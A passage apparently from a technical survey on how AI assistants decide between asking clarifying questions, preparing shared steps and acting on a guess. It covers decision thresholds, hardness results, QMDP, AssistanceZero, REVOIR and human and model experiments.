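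| | User wants help | User does not want help |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Each option's expected value is a linear function of p, and the best option at any p is the one whose line is highest. Doing nothing and asking are equally good at p = 0.25, and asking and acting are equally good at p = 0.75. The program should therefore do nothing below 0.25, ask between the two thresholds and act above 0.75.

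The thresholds depend on the circumstances. If the user is concentrating on another task, an unwanted action does more harm, so the program should be surer before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so it should act at a lower probability. If asking became worse by 0.2 in both columns, the two thresholds would meet at 0.5 and the program should never ask.

The threshold between asking and acting is another way to express the break-even point for the pie. Acting is worth 7.5 if the guess is right and 3.0 if it is wrong, while asking is worth 6.5 either way, so acting is better when the probability p of guessing right is above 0.78. The pie example has no lower threshold because Alice definitely wants a pie, so doing nothing is never best.

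Horvitz recommended "doing less" and doing it correctly when the user's goal is uncertain, although LookOut did not have preparing first as a separate option. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

Horvitz also found that people wanted more time with longer messages before accepting help, so LookOut delayed its offers. Waiting can also break the tie in case A by making a question less disruptive. If Alice is on the phone while the robot makes the crust, a question might reduce the payoff by 2 at the start but only by 1 afterwards. The payoff from preparing first would then be 1 higher than from asking first.

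### From the situation to the strategy

In this table, w is what a useless preparation costs, which is 2.5 for the crust.

| Situation | Strategy favoured | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The person is out, and some steps serve every likely goal | Prepare first | At least one such step fits into the wait |
| The person is home and may reveal the goal unprompted | Prepare first | qc > rw |
| The shared steps may turn out to be useless | Ask first | rw > qc |
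| The person may leave before the shared steps are done | Ask first | ℓ × (loss from missing the chance to ask) > qc |
| The best guess is probably right, or easy to repair | Guess and correct | (1 − p)K < c |
| A wrong guess would be hard to undo | Ask before the irreversible step | (1 − p)K > c |
| One result nearly suits every goal | Deliver it without asking | Its shortfall is less than c |
| Several choices are open at the same step | Ask about them together | The combined expected loss exceeds the penalty for one message |

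An assistant does not need exact values for all of these quantities. With apple at 0.5 and c at 1, the robot should ask whenever K is above 2, so it could overestimate K's true value of 4.5 several times and still choose correctly. The time and ingredients in K are also fairly easy to estimate. Errors the person doesn't notice are harder to include because nobody reports them.

p is a bigger problem because it comes from the assistant's own belief. An assistant that is 90% sure of its guesses but right only 60% of the time will guess when it should ask. Each time, it will lose 1.8 on average instead of the 1 it would lose by asking.

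People differ in how much they mind being asked a question, and Zhang and colleagues point out that an assistant does not know this in advance. They therefore report task reward and attention separately instead of choosing a fixed trade-off between them. LookOut let users enter their own values for each outcome or set the two thresholds directly.

The hardest input to estimate is probably r, the chance that preparation serves none of the person's goals, because it depends on goals the assistant has not thought of. A few percentage points can change the decision. Gulati and colleagues give some reason to suspect that r is often high. On one set of short tasks, they supplied the missing information about 10% of the way through. By then, 38% of the steps the AI agents had taken did not appear in runs with complete instructions. Some of those steps were useful exploration, so 38% is an upper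 limit on the waste, but even a third of that would make asking first the better choice in the example with q = 0.3.

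## How an assistant can compute the choice

The break-even formulas for the pie are short because the robot has only one thing to learn. In a larger task, an assistant looking for the best policy has to consider every belief it might reach. The person can respond to each action in several ways, each response can change the assistant's belief, and the best next action depends on the new belief. If the assistant can take 4 actions and the person can respond to each in 3 ways, every step multiplies the number of sequences by 12. There are about 250,000 sequences after five steps and about 62 billion after ten.

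The belief can also be too large to store. No computer could list a probability for each of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses in the Minecraft game.

### Why a fast exact method is unlikely

Fern and colleagues proved that the problem is hard even if the person's goal is the only thing the assistant cannot see. Deciding whether some policy reaches a target reward within a certain number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a completely predictable effect on the world.

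PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

Actions with predictable effects usually make a POMDP easier to solve, but they do not help here because the person's behaviour can still be random. The proof uses this randomness to turn a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. The person and the assistant take turns setting variables to true or false, and the person chooses at random. The hidden goal is one condition from a list, and the assistant gets a reward of 1 if that condition holds at the end.

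Suppose the two possible goals are "at least one of x and y is true" and "at least one of x and y is false", with equal odds. If the person sets x first, the assistant can always earn 1 by giving y the opposite value. If the assistant must set y first, it earns only 0.75 on average. With many variables, the assistant needs a good reply to every sequence of choices the person might make, and deciding whether such replies exist is PSPACE-complete.

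Fern and colleagues call such puzzles "pathological" compared with realistic tasks, because the person's moves reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late. In a realistic task, the person's actions usually give clues to the goal, as when someone who wants a blueberry pie reaches for the blueberries. The hardness result applies to methods that must work for every possible task, so a shortcut can still do well on realistic ones.

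### Offering the most likely help

The simplest shortcut is a myopic policy, which considers only the next step. Fern and colleagues showed that it is nearly optimal for a restricted class of tasks called helper action MDPs. In these tasks, the assistant makes an offer before each of the person's moves, such as opening a door or suggesting a folder. The class has three conditions:

- The person can do the task competently without help.
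- The person accepts an offer whenever it suits their goal.
- An unsuitable offer does no harm.

The assistant earns 1 for each accepted offer. Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete if the world has random effects, but the myopic policy is easy to compute. Under the myopic policy, the assistant crosses off every goal that the person's moves have ruled out, adds up the prior probabilities of the remaining goals that each offer suits, and makes the offer with the largest total.

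Its regret is the difference between its reward and that of an assistant that knows the goal, which here equals the number of rejected offers. Fern and colleagues proved that

expected regret ≤ H(P₀) ≤ log₂|Θ|,

where H(P₀) is the entropy of the prior over the goals and |Θ| is the number of candidate goals.

The proof shows that each rejection at least halves the total prior probability of the remaining goals. If the offer suited goals with at least half of that probability, the rejection eliminates those goals. If it suited goals with less than half, no other possible offer suited more, so the move the person made instead is also consistent with less than half. After n rejections, the remaining goals have a total prior probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. The true goal θ is always one of them, so n cannot exceed −log₂ P(θ). The average of this limit over all goals is the entropy.

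For three goals with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the limit is 1.49 rejected offers on average. For 226 equally likely folders, the number in one of the experiments, it is 7.8. The limit does not grow with the length of the task. In some tasks, no policy can have an expected regret below half of log₂|Θ|, so there is little room for improvement. The assistant does not need an accurate prior. If it wrongly treated the three goals as equally likely, the limit would rise only to 1.58.

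This policy is biased towards guessing because it includes no questions and gives the assistant no reason to hold back an offer that might be wrong. That works well for suggested folders, which a user can ignore, but Alice cannot ignore a wrong pie that has used up her fruit and an hour of her evening. The simulated kitchen that Fern and colleagues built also falls outside the class, because its users could not ignore the helper's actions.

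### Acting as if the doubt were about to vanish

QMDP works for a wider range of tasks. The assistant first solves an ordinary planning problem for each candidate goal, then averages the results:

value of a = Σ b(θ) × Q*(s, a; θ).

As before, Q*(s, a; θ) is the most reward the assistant could get by taking action a first if it knew the goal. Javdani (2017) calls the method hindsight optimization in *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy* and explains that it amounts to assuming all uncertainty will vanish at the next step. The estimates are therefore never too low and often too high.

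QMDP is good at finding robust steps. Each step of the crust is worth 7.5 whichever filling Alice wants, so the average is also 7.5 and the robot starts with the crust. Its problems begin once the crust is ready. The table gives the total reward for the job if Alice is at home. The true values assume that the robot makes the best choices afterwards.

| Next action | QMDP's estimate | True value |
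|---|---|---|
| Wait for one step | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Ask Alice | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Add apples | 6.0 | 5.25 |

The robot expects to know which filling Alice wants after one step whatever it does, so a question seems to bring no advantage and loses 1, while waiting seems to lose only 0.5. Adding apples is worth 7.5 if Alice wants them and still 4.5 if she does not, because the robot expects to discover the mistake before baking.

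So the robot waits. In the running example it learns nothing unless Alice answers or objects, so its estimates don't change, it waits again at every step, and Alice never gets a pie. The robot would add apples only if their probability were above 0.83, and it would ask only if asking had a smaller penalty than waiting one step. Fern and colleagues likewise point out that QMDP often leads an assistant to do nothing when the goal is very unclear.

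The assistant can solve this problem by simulating a few steps ahead, updating its belief after each simulated response, and using QMDP only to value the situation at the end. When the robot looks one step ahead, the estimate for waiting falls to 6.5, the same as for asking, because the robot accounts for still being unsure after the wait. With two steps of lookahead, the estimate for waiting falls to 6.0, and the robot asks.

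Looking ahead takes computing time that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Fern and colleagues measured this in a game where a player crosses a grid of 49 squares and a helper opens doors. With simulated players, looking ahead raised the share of actions saved from 54% to 62%, but the time to choose each move rose from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the kitchen game, looking ahead made no significant difference. Lookahead should matter most when the helper can ask questions, which neither game allowed.

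Fern and colleagues also tested two simpler variants of QMDP, without lookahead, on 12 people. In the door game, these saved 51% and 55% of the players' actions, compared with 25% for opening doors at random and 78% for a helper that was given the goal. In the kitchen, a helper that waited until it was fairly sure of the recipe saved 54%, and one that waited less saved 64%. The second helper valued each action as if it would help only once and the user would do everything else, which probably explains why it waited less.

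### When information arrives by itself

QMDP's assumption is more reasonable if the person keeps revealing their goal while the assistant works. Javdani used QMDP for a robot arm that people steer with a joystick while the robot adds movements of its own. In one experiment, 23 people tried to position a fork above one of three pieces of food. Another method predicted which piece the person wanted and helped only once it was confident. With that method, the task took 29 seconds on average, and the person had help for 31% of the time.

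The QMDP robot started by turning the fork and moving it towards all three pieces, which is a form of preparing first. People using it picked up their chosen piece more often, finished sooner and moved the joystick less than with the rival method. They also liked it more but felt less in control.

In an easier task, 10 people picked up objects from a table, and the QMDP robot was again faster. People tended to prefer the rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant. One participant disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". If people mind losing control, the reward function should include a penalty for that, as it does for interrupting them.

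The robot also should not count its own movements as evidence of what the person wants. If it moves the fork towards one piece and then infers from the fork's new position that the person wants that piece, it becomes more confident without having learned anything. Javdani avoided this by updating the robot's belief about the goal only from the person's joystick movements.

### AssistanceZero

QMDP requires a separate plan for every goal, which is impossible when the goal could be any of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the exact calculation with predictions from a neural network. Their Minecraft world measures 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, with ten types of block and more than 20,000 possible actions, although only a few are valid at any moment. Only the person sees the planned house, as a transparent blueprint.

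The network receives the history of the game so far and makes four predictions:

- the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house;
- the person's next action;
- which of the assistant's own actions are promising;
- the total reward still to come.

The first prediction replaces a belief over whole houses. It needs only 11,000 numbers, one for each type of block at each of 1,100 positions. These numbers do not record how the blocks depend on one another, such as all the walls having the same height. But the network can revise all of them after each move, so one broken block can change its prediction for an entire wall.

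To choose an action, the assistant uses Monte Carlo tree search, which the program AlphaZero used to play chess and Go. The search repeats four steps many times:

1. Pick an assistant action that has a high estimated value or that the search has rarely tried.
2. Draw the person's response at random from the predicted actions.
3. Estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted blocks, and repeat from step 1 until the search reaches a new situation.
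4. Use the network to estimate the remaining reward there, and update the values of the actions that led to it.

The assistant then favours the actions that the search tried most often. After each simulated move by the person, the network predicts the house again. The search can therefore compare placing an uncertain block now with waiting to see the person's next move, without assuming that this move will remove all uncertainty about the house.

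Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant with simulated people, and its performance depended on how those people were simulated. In five minutes, real players completed 42% of a house, while simulated players trained only to maximise reward completed at least 96%. Assistants trained with these simulated players did worst when paired with other simulated players. The best simulations combined imitation of 18 recorded games with a search for good moves.

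The table compares the assistants on houses outside the training set. The first test used a purely imitative simulated player, and the second used one that also searched. The PPO entry is the best version of the standard reinforcement learning method that learned to build almost nothing. The autocomplete assistant predicts what the person would do next. The last baseline is the same network after further training on recordings of an expert human helper.

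| Test | Assistant | Player's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 200 | – |
| First | PPO | 191 | 7.2% |
| First | AssistanceZero | 158 | 27.0% |
| Second | None | 245 | – |
| Second | Autocomplete | 240 | 2.3% |
| Second | Imitation of an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| Second | AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

When Laidlaw and colleagues removed the network's memory of earlier moves, the assistant did not help. Its success therefore depended on evidence it gathered over time.

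In another test, 16 people each built the same house five times. The first time was for practice. They then built it alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

The assistant waits, prepares and guesses at different points in the same game. It watches the player outline the foundation, then digs it out. After seeing part of a roof, it completes the rest while the player works elsewhere. The scoring favours such guesses because a block that is right with probability p has an immediate expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive whenever p is above 0.5.

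AssistanceZero cannot ask questions, because it can only move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to chatbots by treating messages as actions. One language model would play a person whose task is hidden from the assistant, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. They expect this to encourage clarifying questions, since a question could raise the final score even if it made no immediate progress.

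### Guarantees for repeated games

Nobody has proved how close AssistanceZero comes to the best policy. The methods of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues do have a guarantee, the share of about 63%, but only for a game with one move each per round. The proof makes three main assumptions:

- The person's preference can change from round to round, but the order of the preferences is fixed in advance and cannot depend on what the assistant does.
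- The assistant sees the reward after each round but never the preference.
- Both the person and the assistant follow the prescribed learning methods.

The third assumption is hard for a real person to meet. The method works out a plan for both the person and the assistant and changes it only rarely, so that the assistant has time to adapt.

Even in this simple game, 10 preferences and 10 possible moves on each side give 10²⁰ pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid checking them all by treating the assistant's policy as a menu. Each item pairs a move by the person with the assistant's response, and the person chooses the item that suits them best. Adding an item to a menu helps at least as much as adding it to a longer menu that contains all the same items. Fast approximate methods exist for problems with such diminishing returns, and these lead to the 63% figure.

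The guarantee allows for a shortfall while both sides are learning. Over T rounds, the total shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two agree beforehand on a code that lets the person announce a new policy through their moves, the total grows roughly as T^(1/2), and halving the average takes about four times as many rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open what happens in long interactions with a single preference, where the assistant has to choose between asking, preparing and guessing.

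### The objection from deep learning

All these methods specify how the assistant should use its uncertainty about the goal. Large neural networks have no such specification, which is the main reason Shah gives for not working on assistance games. Deep learning searches for a program that scores well in training, and that program then makes the decisions. To behave like the assistant in an assistance game, the program would have to remain uncertain about what people want and learn by observing them. But, Shah writes, "we have no idea how to design the learned program". Training constrains only its behavior on the training examples, and many different programs could behave identically on those.

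Shah would be more enthusiastic if general AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search. He also notes that no good techniques exist for maintaining explicit probabilities over complicated reward functions.

An experiment with AssistanceZero partly answers this objection. Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training and let the network choose actions by itself. The network built 27.3% of the house, compared with 27.0% with the search. A neural network can therefore learn to act well when it is unsure of the goal, without running an explicit planner each time it acts.

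Shah's concern about unfamiliar situations remains, because the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses. Suppose a chatbot learns during training to ask questions at the right times. It may have learned to ask when the answer would change what it does, or to ask when a request is short. If the short requests in training were always the unclear ones, both rules would produce the same behaviour there. But if a long request lacked one crucial detail, only the first rule would lead the chatbot to ask about it.

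Designers can also keep part of the calculation outside the network. REVOIR, for example, combines a language model's estimates with a one-step lookahead. This makes the rule for asking explicit, so a designer can check which probabilities and values led to a question. But the estimates still come from a trained network, and if they are badly wrong in an unfamiliar situation, the rule will give the wrong answer too.

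## Experiments that set asking against acting

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with other ways of deciding when to ask, first on ambiguous questions and then on household cooking. REVOIR estimates the value of asking and the value of acting, including any correction that may follow, and chooses the option with the higher value.

### How REVOIR makes the choice

Suppose a user asks "Who won the last World Cup?" without naming the sport. Before each reply, REVOIR goes through five steps:

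1. A language model writes about five guesses at what the user means, such as men's football or women's rugby. It scores how well each guess fits the conversation so far, and REVOIR turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
2. The model proposes five questions. For each question, it plays the user under every guess in turn and writes the reply that such a user would give.
3. After each simulated reply, REVOIR updates the weights and the model drafts the answer it would then give.
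4. The model also drafts the answer it could give now. If the user will be able to object, it simulates their corrections too.
5. The model scores each draft from 0 to 1 against the possible meanings. REVOIR averages the scores using the weights, subtracts the costs and compares the totals.

The value of answering now includes the value of a second attempt if the user objects, as in the two-part formula for guessing. REVOIR approximates the probability of a correction as 1 minus the largest weight.

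Suppose, with invented numbers, that the largest weight is 0.5 and that a draft would score 0.5 on average now but 0.9 after a question or a correction. A question and a correction each carry a penalty of 0.1, and a question would settle the meaning.

| | The first answer is final | The user can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer now | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 |
| Ask, then answer | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.8 |

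REVOIR should ask in the first case and answer in the second, where the user would have to reply to a question every time but correct an answer only half the time.

In the question-answering test, messages carried no penalty up to a word limit. Beyond it, the penalty rose steadily, reaching 1 at twice the limit. Short questions were therefore not penalized, so REVOIR could benefit from asking more of them as long as it predicted a better answer.

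### Ambiguous questions, with and without corrections

The questions came from CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 questions that each have several possible meanings. GPT-4o-mini played the user, who had one of those meanings in mind, and also scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The conversation ended with the assistant's first answer in one version of the test, while in the other the user could correct the assistant up to five times.

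The table gives averages for assistants running on Llama-3.1-8B. ReAct is a common way of prompting a model to write out its reasoning before each action. The "information gain" assistant worked like REVOIR but valued certainty instead of good answers, and the "confidence threshold" assistant asked questions until its confidence reached a set level.

| Assistant | Questions, if the answer is final | Score | Questions plus corrections, if the user can correct | Score |
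|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, lowest word limit | 1.94 | 0.537 | 2.24 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, highest word limit | 5.57 | 0.553 | 3.85 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, highest word limit | 9.06 | 0.536 | 10.21 | 0.556 |
| Confidence threshold | 3.86 | 0.522 | 11.86 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 5.09 | 0.568 |

When corrections became possible, REVOIR asked roughly half as many questions at every word limit. Its total of questions and corrections fell at six of the seven limits but rose at the lowest, from 1.94 to 2.24. The total rose for every other method.

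REVOIR's advantage was mostly that it took less effort. When answers could be corrected, ReAct scored slightly higher than REVOIR at its lowest limit but needed more than twice as many questions and corrections. The scores cover a narrow range, since even an assistant that knew the right answer and put it in its own words scored only 0.619. When answers could not be corrected, REVOIR's first 1.94 questions closed about a third of the gap between a direct answer's score and 0.619. That is a gain of 0.02 per question, so a user who would accept a larger drop in score to avoid a question would be better off with a direct answer.

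With Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR scored higher than every form of ReAct in both versions of the test. When the answer was final, the information-gain and threshold methods came close to REVOIR's score, but on GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Letting GPT-5.4-mini reason longer under ReAct did not make it better at deciding when to ask. Above the "low" setting, the model asked very few questions, and its scores did not improve consistently.

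Two other models complicate the result. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked few questions under any method, and it almost stopped asking when it expected corrections, except under the information-gain method. An assistant can therefore ask less without REVOIR's calculation. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better when it answered directly, with some reasoning, than under any method that allowed questions. Its direct answers were often lists like the one of Santa actors, and the scoring favoured such lists.

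Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested a less helpful user, who brushed off a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR does not account for such replies, but it still scored highest on both Llama models when the answer was final.

Nine people then checked some of the simulated user's decisions. They agreed with it in 72 of 89 conversations, but would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected. Real users may therefore send fewer corrections than REVOIR received in the test. This would save them effort but leave more of the assistant's misunderstandings uncorrected.

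### Cooking for someone with hidden preferences

The second test used a benchmark from *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) for assistants that have to discover people's preferences by asking. An assistant prepares breakfast in a text simulation with more than 230 objects. A person might ask for an omelette without mentioning that they want non-dairy milk or expect drinks before food. The score is the percentage of the person's preferences that the finished meal satisfies.

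Patel and colleagues also developed a training method, Reflection-DPO, for this task. A teacher model knows the person's preferences, and a student model learns to copy its actions. The student can also learn to ask a question if the answer would help it predict the teacher's actions.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran REVOIR on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to match the earlier tests and took the other results in this table from Patel and colleagues. "New people" are those whose preferences did not appear in the training data or in REVOIR's examples.

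| Assistant | Preferences satisfied, familiar people | Preferences satisfied, new people | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22.2–22.4 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0–2.1 |
| Teacher that knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

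REVOIR, given examples of people's preferences in its prompt and no training for the task, satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as Reflection-DPO, which satisfied 43% to 44%. When REVOIR helped familiar people, the examples included their own preferences, so its 56% for new people better indicates how it would do with a stranger.

Much of the improvement came from how REVOIR stored its belief. The version in the table gave each possible preference its own probability, so it could be sure about the milk and unsure about the drinks. Another version, which compared complete lists of preferences, satisfied only 33% to 36% without examples, about the same as ReAct, even though it used the same rule for asking and asked about as many questions.

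REVOIR asked all its questions before it began to cook, then made a complete plan and carried it out. This is the two-phase arrangement that cannot express the pie plan. The other assistants could ask while they worked, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues regard the restriction as a handicap.

The test gives little evidence about preparing first. Nobody told the other assistants to do the shared steps before asking, and they differed from REVOIR in many other ways. The simulated person was also always available to answer, so preparing first could not save waiting time.

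Nguyen-Hien and colleagues name one-step lookahead as a limit of REVOIR. An assistant that values questions one at a time can dismiss two that are useful only together. Suppose a recipe changes only if someone avoids both milk and eggs. If each restriction is unlikely, the assistant may ask about neither, because one answer alone seems too unlikely to change the recipe. The researchers also say that REVOIR cannot yet mix questions freely with steps of a longer job, and that it still needs testing with real users.

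### How people choose between asking and acting

Tsvilodub and colleagues studied how people choose between asking and acting. If people follow something like the break-even formula, which multiplies the chance of an error by how bad the error would be, uncertainty should affect their choice more when acting on a wrong guess would have worse consequences or covering every possibility would take more effort.

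In their first experiment, 125 people read short scenes such as the one with the bartender. The customer either almost certainly wanted one kind of drink or was equally likely to want either of two kinds. The bar had two or four drinks of each kind. Participants chose between asking what the customer wanted, listing every drink, and listing only one kind.

When the full list was long, doubt about the customer's wishes made people more likely to ask (an effect of 1.58 on the log-odds scale, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 2.48). When the list was short, doubt had no clear effect on asking (−0.21, with an interval from −0.99 to 0.58), and people listed everything more often instead. The effect of doubt on asking therefore depended on the length of the list, as the formula predicts.

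Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted their expected-regret model to these choices. In the model, the probability of asking is

P(ask) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ × (regret − c))),

where c is the regret at which someone is equally likely to ask or act, and τ controls how sharply the probability changes around that point. The fitted averages were 3.60 for τ and 0.18 for c. Putting the fitted averages into the formula gives these approximate probabilities, with the smaller of the two possible losses as the regret:

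| Situation | Chance of naming the wrong kind | Burden of a full list | Regret | Probability of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, long list | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 62% |
| Unsure, short list | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 44% |
| Nearly sure, long list | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 49% |
| Nearly sure, short list | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 44% |

Doubt raises the probability of asking from 49% to 62% when the list is long, but leaves it at 44% when the list is short. Models without the uncertainty or without the cost fit the data less well. The full model reproduced how often people asked, but not all their other choices, such as their tendency to choose the kind of drink the scene had mentioned last when they listed only one kind.

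The second experiment tested actions instead of answers. In one scene, a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Opening the wrong cabinet does little harm. In a scene where a mistake would do more harm, the participant might break down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. The analysis covered 118 people, who rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to ask, act or do something else.

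Going from one possible action to two raised the rating for asking by 18.6 points when the cost of an error was low and by 21.2 when it was high. These estimates are too close to show that cost changed the effect of uncertainty. Higher cost by itself raised the rating for asking by about 4.5 points. The paper concludes that uncertainty and cost interacted in both experiments, but the evidence for an interaction is clear only in the first.

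Adding a third action had almost no further effect on asking, but it made people less willing to act. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that people first decide whether they know enough and only then compare the available actions. Their model has the same two stages, but they fitted it only to the first experiment. They point out that a tedious list of drinks and a broken door are hard to compare on one scale.

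In both experiments, people imagined the situation and faced no consequences. Neither experiment varied how much trouble a question would cause. They show that people respond to doubt and to how serious an error would be, but not whether people ask the right number of questions.

### Whether models ask when they are about to err

A model can ask often and still fail to ask when a question would help. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, examined this in a puzzle game. A person sees a target pattern and tells an AI partner which pieces to place. The AI cannot see the target and has 24 pieces, many of them similar, so a request for "the pink spiral" may fit two of them.

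Three OpenAI models received the same recorded instructions. The researchers counted how often each model asked for clarification and checked whether it asked more often on turns where the AI in the original recording had placed the wrong piece. The table covers the version in which the models saw pictures of the pieces.

| Model | Asked, all instructions | Asked where the recorded AI was wrong | Asked where the recorded AI was right |
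|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 22.3% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.2% | 2.9% | 3.5% |

Only GPT-5 asked significantly more often on the turns that had gone wrong. When the models read a description of the pieces instead, GPT-5 asked on 23.8% of turns but no longer clearly targeted the difficult ones. The comparison is indirect because the recorded AI made the mistakes, and GPT-5 or GPT-5.5 might not have made the same ones.

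Poelitz and colleagues also tested whether the models' uncertainty predicted their own mistakes. In a separate request, they asked each model for a probability for every piece and calculated the entropy of those probabilities. They then compared randomly chosen pairs of one wrong and one right placement. With pictures, entropy was higher for the wrong placement 55% of the time for GPT-4.1, 60% for GPT-5 and 66% for GPT-5.5. Guessing would give 50%.

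Vague instructions raised the models' uncertainty more than confusing pieces did. Each step towards a vaguer instruction lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 21 percentage points and raised its entropy by about 0.45 bits. Each step towards a board with more look-alikes lowered its accuracy by 12 points but raised its entropy by only 0.08 bits. With look-alikes on the board, a model often shifted its confidence from the right piece to a similar one instead of becoming less sure. A model following the ask-or-act rule would then act, because p would look high.

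A wrong guess does less harm if the person catches it. Poelitz and colleagues therefore showed recorded GPT-4.1 placements to 210 people, who played the person giving instructions, and gave different groups different information.

| What people saw | Wrong placements accepted | Right placements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1's original message | 78% | 79% |
| The message and an exact description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
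| The same, with doubt expressed only on some wrong placements | 36% | 74% |
| The same, with doubt expressed when GPT-4.1's entropy was high | 50% | 60% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% |

With only the original message, people could not tell right placements from wrong ones, so they could not reliably correct the errors. Describing the chosen piece helped, even though GPT-4.1's choices were the same. Expressing doubt helped most when the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to express it, which a real assistant cannot do. When the researchers used GPT-4.1's entropy instead, people also rejected many right placements. An assistant that guesses should therefore at least say exactly what it did. Participants judged recorded turns without continuing the games, so the study did not measure how well they would have repaired the errors.

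Agents on longer jobs also ask at inconvenient times. Gulati and colleagues tested three models in 100 sessions each on office tasks with missing information, which the models could request from a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Asking more often did not lead to more success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%. GPT-5.2's questions were usually more specific, so vague wording does not explain the gap. The models also differ in many other ways, so these results cannot separate the effect of their questions from that of their general ability.

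### Scoring accuracy against questions

To compare assistants that ask different numbers of questions, He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, combine accuracy and questions in one score:

utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step).

Accuracy is the share of steps on which a robot gives the right help. A robot that is right half the time without asking scores 0.5, the same as one that asks once at every step and is always right (1 / 2).

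This measure treats questions as more expensive than the pie example does. There, the robot's best guess is also right half the time, but asking earns 1.25 more than guessing. The formula also makes a question more expensive as the robot improves. If a robot has been right on A of T steps and has asked K questions, its utility is A / (T + K). One more question that adds g correct steps raises the score only if

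(A + g) / (T + K + 1) > A / (T + K),

which simplifies to g > utility. A robot with a score of 0.8 should therefore ask only if the answer will add more than 0.8 correct steps. An answer that settles a single coin toss adds only 0.5.

An answer can meet this condition if the robot remembers it. In tests by He and colleagues, robots helped simulated people in their homes over several days, with 12 opportunities to help each day. The robots used Qwen3.5-27B to interpret what they saw and kept a record of earlier answers. If a robot learns on Monday that someone likes tea after lunch, it may not need to ask again that week. The value of a question then includes its benefit to all the later jobs it improves, which gives the robot a reason to ask early.

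Robots that could ask generally did better than robots that always acted on their best guess. The difference was clearer when the robots had only video and no written description of what the person was doing. But asking more questions did not always lead to higher utility. A robot with examples of good questions in its prompt was accurate but asked the most questions. Robots that had learned when to ask, either by reinforcement learning or by treating a question as a way of deferring to the person, were also accurate but asked fewer.

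Another method, which made the model reason about its uncertainty, had a high utility on several later days but a lower average accuracy than the two learned methods. A method can therefore get a high utility by asking fewer questions as well as by helping better. The score also counts every wrong result as zero, whether the robot brought the wrong cup or broke a cup. He and colleagues acknowledge that the score gives every question the same penalty, and that they tested only one simulated person at a time.

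### Saving some questions for later

An assistant can also ask a few questions, act, and ask more once it has seen the result. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a cooperative version of Battleship. A "captain" searches for hidden ships on a grid of 64 squares. On each turn, the captain can fire at a square or ask a partner who sees the whole board a yes-or-no question. The captain has 40 shots and 15 questions.

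The hidden information here is the position of the ships, not what the partner wants. A shot also reveals whether a square contains a ship, so the captain learns from acting even without being corrected. The game is still a useful comparison because a captain who uses every question at the start has none left when new doubts arise.

Grand and colleagues gave some language models a rule that looks one step ahead. It compares the chance that the best shot would hit now with the chance that it would hit after a question:

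ask if γ × P(hit after the answer) > P(hit now).

With γ set to 0.95, the rule slightly favours shooting at once. If the best shot has a 40% chance of hitting now and would have a 45% chance after a question, the captain should ask, since 0.95 × 0.45 is about 0.43, which is more than 0.40. If the question would raise the chance only to 42%, the captain should shoot.

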